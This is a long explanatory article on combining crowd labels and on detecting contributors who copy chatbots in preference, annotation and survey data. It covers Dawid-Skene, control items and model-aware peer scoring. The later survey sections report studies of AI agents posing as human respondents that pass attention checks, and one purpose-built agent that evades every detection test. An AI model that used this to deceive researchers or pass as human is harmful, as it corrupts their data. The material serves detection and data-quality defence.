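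Software then merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For every pair of answers, it counts how many people put one above the other. It accepts the clearest results first and skips any that would contradict those it has already accepted. If two people rank the answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, all three put A and B above C, and A beats B by two to one, so the merged order is A, B, C.

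With three rankers, two identical rankings always win, because they have at least two of the three votes on every pair. Two volunteers who submitted the same chatbot-generated ranking would therefore decide the result, whatever the third person thought.

OpenAssistant tried to keep ChatGPT out. Its guidelines forbade pasting in ChatGPT's answers, moderators banned people they caught doing so and deleted their contributions, and the team searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that some ChatGPT text probably remains. These measures were all designed to catch AI use in written messages, though, and rankings contain no text to search.

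### When several people copy the same model

Now return to the five people and the blurred cat, and let some of them copy their answer from a single AI model that is also right 80% of the time. With two copiers, the majority can go right in two ways. If the model is right, at least one of the three honest people must be right as well, which has a probability of 99.2%. If the model is wrong, all three must be right, which has a probability of only 51.2%. The majority's accuracy is then

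$$0.8 \times 0.992 + 0.2 \times 0.512 = 0.896.$$

| People who copy the model | Accuracy of the majority | Share of the model's errors that become the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 94.2% | 18% |
| 2 of 5 | 89.6% | 49% |
| 3 or more of 5 | 80% | 100% |

If one of the five annotators copies answers from a model, it does no harm here, because the model is 80% accurate, the same as a person judging unaided. If three copy the same model, they always form the majority, so the result is the model's answer even though the project paid for five opinions. Every error the model makes then becomes the consensus, and the developer can't detect this from the votes because three-to-two results are ordinary.

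In practice, some groups of five will contain no copiers and others will contain four. If each contributor has a one-in-three chance of copying, roughly the rate that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for summaries, the majority is right 89.7% of the time on average.

Asking more people helps if few enough of them copy the model. If nine of 27 contributors copy, the majority is right 94.3% of the time, about as often as the majority of five honest contributors. But if more than 37.5% of a very large crowd copies, fewer than half of its votes will be right whenever the model is wrong ($0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$). Past that share, adding people makes the majority more likely to repeat the model's errors.

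### Weighting people by their errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless contributors equal weight. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, was designed to improve on this by repeatedly estimating how reliable each contributor is, even when the right answers are unknown.

1. **Guess the true labels.** A simple start is to take the majority answer for each picture.
2. **Estimate each person's error pattern.** Among the pictures that now count as leopards, find how often each person said "leopard" and how often "cheetah". Do the same for the pictures that count as cheetahs.
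3. **Estimate the labels again**, this time giving each vote the weight that the person's error pattern justifies.
4. **Repeat** the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step uses the formula

$$P(\text{true label of picture } i \text{ is } k) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,v_{ij}},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pictures with label $k$, $v_{ij}$ is person $j$'s answer, and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,\,v_{ij}}$ is the probability that person $j$ gives that answer when the truth is $k$.

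For example, Ana is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time. Ana says an animal is a leopard, and the other two say it is a cheetah. Ana's vote gives odds of 19 to 1 for leopard. Ben's and Cal's votes each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for cheetah, which multiply to 2.25 to 1. If leopards and cheetahs are equally common, the probability that the animal is a leopard is about 89%, although the majority said cheetah.

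The method can also handle people who make one kind of error more often than another. If someone recognises 90% of leopards but also calls half of all cheetahs leopards, their answer of "leopard" is only weak evidence (1.8 to 1), while their answer of "cheetah" is much stronger evidence (5 to 1).

The formula multiplies the evidence from each person, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Copying breaks this assumption. Suppose two of the five people copy the model on every picture, and everyone, including the model, is right 80% of the time. The two copiers always vote together, so they agree with the majority 89% of the time, while each honest person agrees with it only 79% of the time. The second step therefore rates the copiers as more accurate, and in the third their joint vote outweighs the other three people even when those three agree (by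 odds of about 67 to 52). The model's answer now wins every time, and accuracy falls from the simple majority's 89.6% to 80%.

Real data show a milder version of this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and checked their answers against the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' simple majority was right on 72.0% of items and Dawid-Skene on 70.7%. On another dataset Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the majority (89.5% against 88.7%), so it doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it can't be relied on to correct shared mistakes.

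A developer needs some outside information to avoid judging contributors only by each other's answers. Control items, which are tasks whose right answer is already known, provide an independent estimate of each contributor's accuracy. They can also reveal shared mistakes. Two honest people who work independently and are each right 80% of the time should both be wrong on about 4 control items in 100, while two people who copy a model with the same accuracy should both be wrong on about 20.

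### Whether different chatbots count as different people

Copying still matters even though people can now choose between many chatbots. Several groups have measured whether answers are independent when, for example, Ben uses one company's model and Cal uses another's, and have mostly found that they are not.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

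Newer models follow the same pattern. On an October 2026 benchmark of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. But their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%).

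The most relevant evidence for preference data comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, to choose the better of two answers. Each model matched the reference label on 91–93% of pairs. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56.

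A standard formula converts a correlation into an effective number of votes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 1.4. The researchers also made ten judges out of five smaller open models by giving each model two different styles of prompt. These ten had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 judges. On a second dataset, which concerned the safety of answers, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average and their majority only 68% of the time. Their vote was slightly worse than picking one of them at random.

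In the five-person example, if two people copied different models that were each 80% accurate and had an error correlation of 0.56, the majority would be right 91.6% of the time. That is better than the 89.6% if both copied the same model, but it recovers less than half of the lost accuracy.

People are not fully independent either, as the Serengeti pictures showed, but they seem to be more independent than AI models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the nine AI models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. The human figure is rough because it treats annotators as interchangeable. Still, it suggests that a developer who pays for human judgement gets variety that extra AI judges can't easily supply, and that contributors who delegate their judgements to AI remove that variety.

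### What AI suggestions do to a crowd's labels

The copiers discussed so far have copied the model's answers without checking them. Many projects openly show people an AI's suggestion and ask them to check it, which sounds much safer. Many Zooniverse projects, for example, now ask volunteers to review labels produced by software.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) registered their hypotheses and then tested the practice in an experiment with 410 annotators, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people annotated each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

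Some annotators worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Without help, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. With suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the form presented them. All five annotators endorsed a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form already highlighted it.

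Annotators still paid attention when they saw suggestions. Every group failed simple comprehension questions about as often, and annotators took no less time with suggestions than without. They also felt more confident in their work. A plausible suggestion seems to change what a reasonable person thinks the right label is.

The suggestions also changed the substance of the data. The crowd applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when working alone and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions. A health department that used the second set would get a rather different idea of why New Yorkers got vaccinated.

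Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the AI, as a developer might. They measured GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against those from the crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because each model had influenced the labels used to grade it, not because either model had improved.

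The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, the models are now old, and the participants were crowd workers with no special knowledge of the subject. Liu and colleagues trained better reward models with annotators who used AI tools. But labels can become more accurate and less independent at the same time, and a developer needs independent labels to test a model or find out what people think. Agreement between annotators, the usual measure of quality, doesn't reveal this problem because it rises when they have all seen the same suggestion. A cheap safeguard is to have people label a random sample of items without suggestions and compare the two sets.

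### Agreement on a question nobody asked

A consensus can be wrong even when nobody has copied anyone else's answer. Five ornithologists who had never met could look at the edited oriole photograph from Brazil and all answer "red-winged blackbird". Their judgements would be independent, and each would correctly describe what the picture shows. The record would still be false, because they would have been asked only to name the species, not to judge whether the photograph is real.

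The two failures need different remedies, because more independent people can outvote a few copiers but will only make everyone more confident that a fake photograph is real. The same problem arises in Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*. An up-vote there means only that somebody said the audio matches the text, so a cloned voice that reads the sentence perfectly should get one, even though the dataset is supposed to contain human speech.

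A project can close part of the gap by asking about authenticity separately, as iNaturalist does with its vote on whether a picture accurately depicts the organism. A record that fails the vote loses its Research Grade, but a record can reach that grade without anyone having considered the question. Gavrilov, Schouten and Manolache point out in *Bugs in Citizen-Science Data* that the grade doesn't measure the picture's quality either. Their AI check of 600 Research Grade pictures of three daisy-like flowers reported another species in about 14% of them.

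Asking voters directly whether an item is authentic doesn't fully solve the problem, because their errors are correlated. They all see the same picture, so a convincing fake will fool them for the same reason. Repeated voting works best against mistakes that come from the voters, such as those caused by tiredness or inexperience, and does very little against deception built into the item. One person with the original camera file is more useful for detecting such deception than a hundred people with only the edited picture.

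What may be fake in preference data is usually the vote, and the other voters never see it.

### When people really do disagree

Combining votes makes sense when there is a right answer and disagreement is a sign of error. For example, a project loses nothing by deleting the answers of volunteers who call a wildebeest a buffalo, even if they make up 30% of the total. But if 30% of people prefer the shorter of two chatbot answers, they haven't made a mistake, and deleting their votes removes information about what the population prefers.

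Majority voting deletes minority preferences quite efficiently. Suppose that in every comparison 30% of people prefer the short answer, and a developer records only the majority of five votes. The short answer will win about 16% of the time, by chance. With 25 voters it will win less than 2% of the time. Extra votes make a species label more accurate, but they almost completely erase the minority from preference data. A reward model trained on the result would learn that practically everyone prefers long answers.

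Dawid-Skene can disadvantage people with minority preferences even more. Someone who consistently prefers short answers might agree with the majority only 30% of the time. The method would then estimate that this person is usually wrong and count their vote for the short answer as evidence for the long one. But contributors who copy a chatbot whose choices usually match the majority's would be rated as highly reliable.

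A consensus also depends on who took part. In a survey of OpenAssistant's contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, and a small number of very active contributors supplied a large share of the data. OpenAssistant collected several rankings of each set of answers because people's preferences vary so much. Merging the rankings hides that variation, and three rankings from such a narrow group may agree for reasons that have little to do with the answers' quality.

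OpenAssistant's guidelines told rankers to prioritize accuracy and helpfulness and to set aside their personal beliefs. Asking rankers to apply a shared standard makes a merged ranking easier to defend. A developer who wants to know what people like should instead keep the percentages, as Coyne recommends. Schroeder and colleagues make a related point about hate speech labels, where the researcher may need a range of perspectives.

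The safest course is to store every vote with an identifier for the person who cast it, and to combine the votes only for a particular use. Snapshot Serengeti did this when it published more than ten million raw classifications alongside its consensus answers. A developer with such a record can take a majority vote on whether the medicine dose is correct and report a percentage for which tone people prefer. If a group of contributors later turns out to have been copying a chatbot, the developer can remove their votes and recount, which is impossible if only the winning answer was kept.

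## Checking contributors with known answers and peer scoring

Outvoting bad contributors stops working once too many of them copy answers from the same model. A project can also test each contributor and give less weight to those who do badly. Organisers usually test people by mixing in control items whose answers they already know.

### How Space Warps weights its volunteers

In Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, volunteers look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies so massive that they bend the light of something behind them, making it appear as an arc or as several copies of itself. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a search in which about 37,000 volunteers looked through 430,000 images of the sky. The team expected to find roughly 90 lenses, about one in every 5,000 images.

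When lenses are this rare, ordinary accuracy doesn't measure effort, because a volunteer who always answered "nothing here" without looking would be right 99.98% of the time.

The team therefore used two kinds of control item. "Sims" were real images of the sky with a simulated lens added, and "duds" were real images that experts had checked and found empty. At first, two images in five were controls, half of them sims and half duds. The share fell to one in ten after a volunteer had seen 60 images, and the team kept it there so that people stayed alert. Volunteers knew they would see controls, but they learned which images were controls only after answering, when a message told them whether they had been right.

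The software keeps two numbers for each volunteer: the share of sims they have spotted, $s$, and the share of duds they have correctly rejected, $d$. Both start at 0.5. Whenever the volunteer classifies an ordinary image, the software updates the odds that it contains a lens:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{1-d} & \text{if the volunteer reports a lens,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-s}{d} & \text{if the volunteer reports nothing.} \end{cases}$$

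Suppose a volunteer has spotted 9 of 10 sims and rejected 8 of 10 duds. If they report a lens, the odds that the image contains one rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so an image that started at 1 in 5,000 moves to about 1 in 1,100. If they report nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 8, to about 1 in 40,000. If the volunteer then misses a sim, their record drops to 9 of 11, and their next report of a lens will raise the odds by a factor of only 4.1.

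Eight reports of a lens from people with the original record would take an image past 95%, where the project counted it as a candidate. Four reports of no lens would take it below one in ten million, where the project stopped showing it. Real volunteers typically needed about ten classifications to reach either limit.

A volunteer who always answers "nothing here" rejects every dud and misses every sim, so the multiplier for their answer is 1/1, which changes nothing. A volunteer who clicks at random has a multiplier of 0.5/0.5, which also changes nothing. A volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one, because the software learns to treat each of their answers as evidence for the opposite.

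The weighted system found about 90% of the sims with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with the same fixed weight for everyone, it always found fewer than 80%. In a second round with harder images, equal weights found fewer than 60%. These figures probably overstate the project's performance a little, since the team had removed the sims that were hardest to see and warns that volunteers will find a smaller share of real lenses.

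### Making good control items

A control item has to look like the rest of the work. If the simulated lenses had looked artificial, volunteers could have learned to spot the simulations and ignored everything else, so the team added the simulated lenses to real images from the same survey.

Controls also have to be hard enough. A blank patch of sky can show whether a volunteer is paying attention, but not whether they can tell a lens from a spiral galaxy. *Space Warps II* (2015) describes a second round with 500 "impostors", which were spiral galaxies, chance alignments and other things that resemble lenses. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020) describes a later search that used about 12,000 simulated lenses, sorted into easy and hard ones. Volunteers who found a hard one got special praise. The team sent no message to those who missed one, because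 some were impossible to see and it didn't want to discourage anyone.

A developer who collects preference data could make similar controls by changing the medicine dose in a correct chatbot answer to a wrong one. An annotator who prefers the altered answer has made a mistake. An obvious error would test only whether annotators are reading, so the developer would also need subtle errors, the equivalent of impostors.

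Using more controls makes it easier to distinguish careful annotators from random clickers. Suppose a careful annotator gets 90% of controls right and a random clicker gets 50%. With ten controls and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of random clickers pass and 7% of careful annotators fail. With 20 controls and a pass mark of 15, these figures fall to about 2% and 1%. But if one item in ten is a control, an annotator has to judge 200 items to complete 20 controls, and many crowd workers leave before then.

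Instant feedback is also riskier in paid work, because workers who are told which items were controls can pass the answers to others. Space Warps volunteers wanted to learn what a gravitational lens looks like and gained nothing by sharing answers. A developer who pays contributors should probably withhold this feedback or replace the controls often.

### Why known answers don't catch delegation

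Control items check whether answers are right, so they can miss annotators who copy right answers from a good model. An annotator who pastes each pair of responses into a chatbot will usually catch an error such as a wrong dose, perhaps more reliably than someone working from memory. The developer would then give this annotator's answers a high weight.

If the developer only wants correct answers, one such annotator deserves the high weight. Several are a problem because the Space Warps formula, like Dawid-Skene, assumes that people's errors are independent. Suppose eight accounts copy the same model, which spots 90% of sims and rejects 80% of duds, as in the example above. When the model mistakes a spiral galaxy for a lens, all eight accounts report a lens, and that single mistake pushes the image past the 95% threshold. Shared mistakes on controls could reveal the copying, but a strong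 model makes few of them.

A high score on control questions is even weaker evidence that annotators answer questions of taste themselves. An annotator could reliably spot wrong doses and still use a chatbot to answer every question about tone.

### Westwood's AI survey respondent

Survey researchers rely on a simpler kind of control item, the attention check. A typical one tells the reader to select "strongly disagree". *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models reliably follow complicated instructions, so such checks may not stop them.

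In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested survey checks against an AI system that posed as invented people. The system passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a model can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer is suspicious. Its answers stayed consistent with each invented person's age, income and education.

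The study won a prize from the journal that published it, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election, all of which were very close.

Westwood showed that an AI system can pass as a person in a survey, but not that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others confuse three things: people who get help from a chatbot, AI agents that complete a survey once given the link, and agents that hold accounts on a survey platform and work there undetected. They think he demonstrated only the second. An agent on a platform such as Prolific would also need a believable account history and would have to get past the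 platform's own checks. They also object that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld his code, although publishing it would have given fraudsters a working tool.

PNAS rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the answer, and another has advised the company. The reply's distinction still seems logically right to me, and it matters for choosing a defence.

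### How many survey respondents are AI agents

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a Prolific-funded study that used Prolific's own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, whereas real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, therefore suspects that old-fashioned scripted bots produced the flagged answers.

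In a trial, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys that AI systems completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, including one that Prolific built, so the trial is weak evidence that the tool would catch an agent designed to avoid detection. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can check the claims, because the company hasn't made the tool available to other researchers.

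In the better study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (PNAS, October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues put 12 detection tests into one survey. They gave it to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human, and also to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms.

Only five of the 12 tests worked, meaning that fewer than 2% of the people failed each one but more than 40% of ordinary commercial AI agents did. The attention check didn't work, and neither did asking respondents directly whether they were AI. The most effective test looked at typing, such as whether its rhythm was unnaturally even. Others included a reverse shibboleth in several parts and instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people can't see. Some of the rejected tests were too hard for people, who failed them more than 16% of the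 time. Without the in-person group, a researcher might have mistaken those people for AI.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

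The samples were small, between 76 and 205 people per platform, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some failures probably came from people who looked up answers or pasted text. But all three studies that compared Mechanical Turk with Prolific, including Xu and Malkin's, found Mechanical Turk far worse. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

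Removing the flagged responses also changed a result. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. Once the researchers excluded the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Westwood was right that attention checks no longer work, although some platforms still have few AI agents, as his critics said. Neither finding shows how many people copy answers from a chatbot. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This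 suggests that delegation could be much more common than autonomous agents, although copying isn't proof of AI use.

Most of the tests that worked also depend on how someone uses the page. For example, a person can photograph two chatbot answers, ask another chatbot which is better and click the button without typing anything or reading the hidden text.

### Questions that people and models answer differently

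Another kind of control item is a question that people and models tend to answer differently. The organisers check which group a contributor's answers resemble, regardless of whether those answers are correct.

Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) tried this in *Just Be Human* with 11 questions from research on cognitive biases. One was how many different two-person committees a group of ten can form. The answer is 45, but people who guess often get it wrong. Another was how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" a reader would expect in four pages of a novel. The researchers put the questions to 1,000 people on Prolific, of whom 914 passed the quality filters, and collected 2,574 sets of answers from 12 language models and Westwood's system. They then trained a standard classifier to tell people from models by their whole pattern of answers.

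The researchers measured the classifier's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen model as more model-like than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The classifier averaged 0.993 on models it had not seen in training. For Westwood's system, the AUC was 0.983. Using only the three most informative questions worked about as well as using all 11.

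The result is impressive, and the models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody checked in person that the 914 respondents were human, but if many had used a chatbot to answer, the classifier could hardly have separated the groups so well. Dgani and colleagues add that the respondents all came from one platform, so the method may do worse on other groups of people.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three AI models to compare how they reached their answers. The models' scores matched people's on 13 tasks. On those tasks, a classifier given only the scores distinguished people from models little better than chance (AUC 0.55), while one given details of their behaviour did much better (0.88). Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of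 Human, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

One task was a CAPTCHA in which participants clicked every square that contained a certain object. People and models did equally well but clicked the squares in a different order. In gambling tasks, the details included whether a participant stuck with a choice after winning and switched after losing.

### How soon such tests expire

Tests that depend on something models can't do will probably stop working first. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) hides a number in a moving pattern, visible only because it moves differently from the background. In December 2025, 99.5% of people could read the number and none of the tested models could. Rmus and colleagues found that models also did badly on several other tasks with moving images. They attribute this to the models seeing only separate screenshots, and expect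 the gap to shrink as models get better at handling video.

Tests that use still pictures already offer little protection. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) concludes that visual attention checks are not inherently robust against AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried tests with pictures or sound, but none was among the five that worked.

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a visual test that exploits models' familiarity with the famous drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Respondents see a sketch in the same style that shows only a duck, and they fail if they call it an example of the illusion. This should catch a model that classifies the sketch from its style alone, but a model developer could fix that mistake quite easily.

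Differences in behaviour should last longer, because making a model more capable doesn't necessarily make it behave more like a person. But someone can train a model to imitate people. Rmus and colleagues tested Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on more than 10 million human decisions in psychological experiments. On three tasks, it passed as human 44% of the time, while the ordinary models passed at most 20% of the time.

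They then trained models to reproduce human behaviour on specific tasks. On average, the trained models' behaviour was 0.22 standard deviations away from people's, compared with more than one for the ordinary models. The trained models imitated people less closely on a task that had not been part of the training, where the distance rose to 0.66.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found the same with agents that experts had built to avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer knew every test and could practise on them, and the tests never caught the finished agent. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so anyone using it to earn money today would make a loss. The cost will presumably fall, and someone who wants to influence the results may be willing to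 pay it anyway.

Organisers should therefore keep their tests secret and change them often. Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating questions from a larger pool and varying the wording. Organisers also need to try each new test on participants known to be human, since it may be too hard for them.

Secrecy doesn't stop annotators from recognising a test question, because a question about committees or moving numbers looks nothing like a comparison of two chatbot answers. An annotator can answer it personally, pass as human, and go back to copying a chatbot for the real work. To catch this, the organiser needs to test annotators on the work itself.

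### Peer scoring

Peer scoring rates contributors by comparing their answers with those of others, without needing known correct answers. The simplest version counts how often two people agree. But if 95% of messages in a dataset are harmless, someone who always answers "harmless" without reading will agree with other contributors nearly all the time.

A better version, called correlated agreement, adds points when two people agree on the same question and subtracts points when one person's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. Somebody who always answers "harmless" agrees just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero. The method still fails against people who copy the same chatbot, because their answers change with the question in the same way and they agree on the same question far more often than they would by chance.

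Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, fix this by also collecting a model's answers and comparing people only within groups of questions to which the model gave the same answer. This removes agreement that comes only from copying the model, leaving agreement that the model's answers don't explain.

Let $X_{i,q}$ be contributor $i$'s answer to question $q$, and $Z_q$ the model's answer. If $j$ is a randomly chosen peer and $q'$ is a different question, the expected score is

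$$S_i = \sum_k P(Z=k)\Big[\Pr(X_{i,q}\sim X_{j,q} \mid Z_q=k) - \Pr(X_{i,q}\sim X_{j,q'} \mid Z_q=Z_{q'}=k)\Big],$$

where $\sim$ means "agrees with" and $k$ runs over the possible answers. The organiser can estimate it as follows.

1. Ask a model to answer the questions, and sort them into groups by its answer.
2. Take a question that the contributor answered, and choose a random peer who answered it too. Add one point if they agree.
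3. Choose another question from the same group that the peer answered. Subtract one point if the contributor's answer to the first question agrees with the peer's answer to the second.
4. Repeat this for all the contributor's questions, and average the points within each group.
5. Add up the averages, weighting each by the group's share of all questions.

With two possible answers, "agrees" usually just means that the answers are the same. On a longer scale, the organiser can learn from the data which answers go together. Answers $h$ and $l$ count as agreeing in group $k$ if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict:

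$$P(h,l \mid k) - P(h \mid k)\,P(l \mid k) > 0.$$

On a five-point scale, for instance, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might count as agreement.

### A worked example

For example, on questions where the model prefers answer A, two honest people might both choose A 50% of the time, both choose B 30% of the time, and differ 20% of the time. Their answers to the same question would then match 80% of the time.

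If their disagreements are evenly split, each of them chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Their answers to two different questions then match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so their score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28.

Two people who copy the model both choose A every time. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same question and 100% of the time across different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0, whereas scoring by agreement alone would have ranked them first.

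To compare this with the older methods, suppose the model prefers B on the other half of the questions, and people's answers follow the same pattern with A and B swapped.

| Pair of contributors | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Peer scoring with the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest people | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Two who copy the model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest person and one copier | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
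| Two who always choose A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Two who click at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The honest pair scores higher than everyone else only in the last column. Their score drops only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28, when the organiser takes the model's answers into account, because most of the overlap between their answers doesn't come from agreeing with the model.

The scores are noisy when a contributor has answered few questions. In this example, chance typically moves an honest person's score by about 0.14 over 20 questions and by 0.05 over 180. Twenty questions are barely enough to distinguish a score of 0.28 from a score of 0. The method also needs several people to answer each question, so a developer who collects one vote per pair of answers can't use it.

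### How well it detects simulated cheats

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference questions. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had answered each question on a five-point scale. Annotators had answered about 180 questions on average.

The researchers didn't know which of the original annotators had cheated, if any, so they treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a language model's answer to every question, some answered at random, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The researchers varied each type's share of the crowd between zero and a fifth over repeated trials.

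The AUC is the probability that a random honest annotator scores higher than a random cheat. When the cheats copied GPT-4, it averaged 0.85 for the new method, 0.70 for correlated agreement, and 0.68 for Dawid-Skene, which estimates each person's reliability from the other answers. The older methods were also less dependable. In the worst tenth of trials, the AUC was 0.77 or lower for the new method and 0.41 or lower for Dawid-Skene, so in those trials Dawid-Skene rated cheats above honest people more often than not.

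The picture changes when the cheats copy weaker models.

| Model the cheats copied | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement | Peer scoring with the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Dawid-Skene does at least as well with all four. The likely reason is that a weak model often disagrees with people, so anyone who copies it looks like a bad annotator, while GPT-4 agrees with people often enough to pass for a good one. Chatbots in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, so the first row is the best guide to current cheating, though it is only one row.

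The researchers also tried three sets of labels for 3,459 social media comments, which workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. When cheats used GPT-4, the new method scored between 0.85 and 0.94 and Dawid-Skene between 0.81 and 0.89. Even when the organiser had the model's answers to only half the questions, the new method beat correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model.

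An AUC of 0.85 still means that the method ranks an honest person below a cheat in 15% of random pairs. Some of the original annotators scored lower than the average cheat. They may have been cheating too, or had hard questions or unusual tastes. An annotator who prefers short answers in a crowd that likes long ones could easily score below zero.

### Where peer scoring fails

The simulated cheats were simpler than real ones are likely to be. They copied every answer, whereas a real annotator might ask a chatbot only about long or technical questions. Such a person would score somewhere between an honest annotator and one who copied every answer. Someone who copied a fifth of their answers would be hard to tell from an honest but slightly careless annotator.

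The organiser also has to guess which model the cheats are using. If the guess is wrong, some of the copied agreement still earns credit. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest. An honest person should do reasonably well whichever model the organiser uses, while a copier should do badly on at least one. This worked when the cheats chose between two models and the organiser had answers from both. But an organiser can't include a model they don't know about, and a chatbot may answer differently after an update or with different instructions. The researchers are less worried about cheats who all use different models, because Dawid-Skene would treat them as outliers. That was plausible for the models they tested, but leading models now make many of the same errors.

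Even the right model doesn't give exactly the same answers every time. The method's guarantee requires two honest people to have more in common than two copiers do, after allowing for the organiser's own sample of the model's answers. This held for every combination the researchers tested except GPT-4 on the preference questions, where two copiers had slightly more in common than two honest people (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure). The method still worked there, probably because copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd and were mostly compared with honest people. If most of the crowd copied, copiers would mostly be compared with each other and could score higher than honest people.

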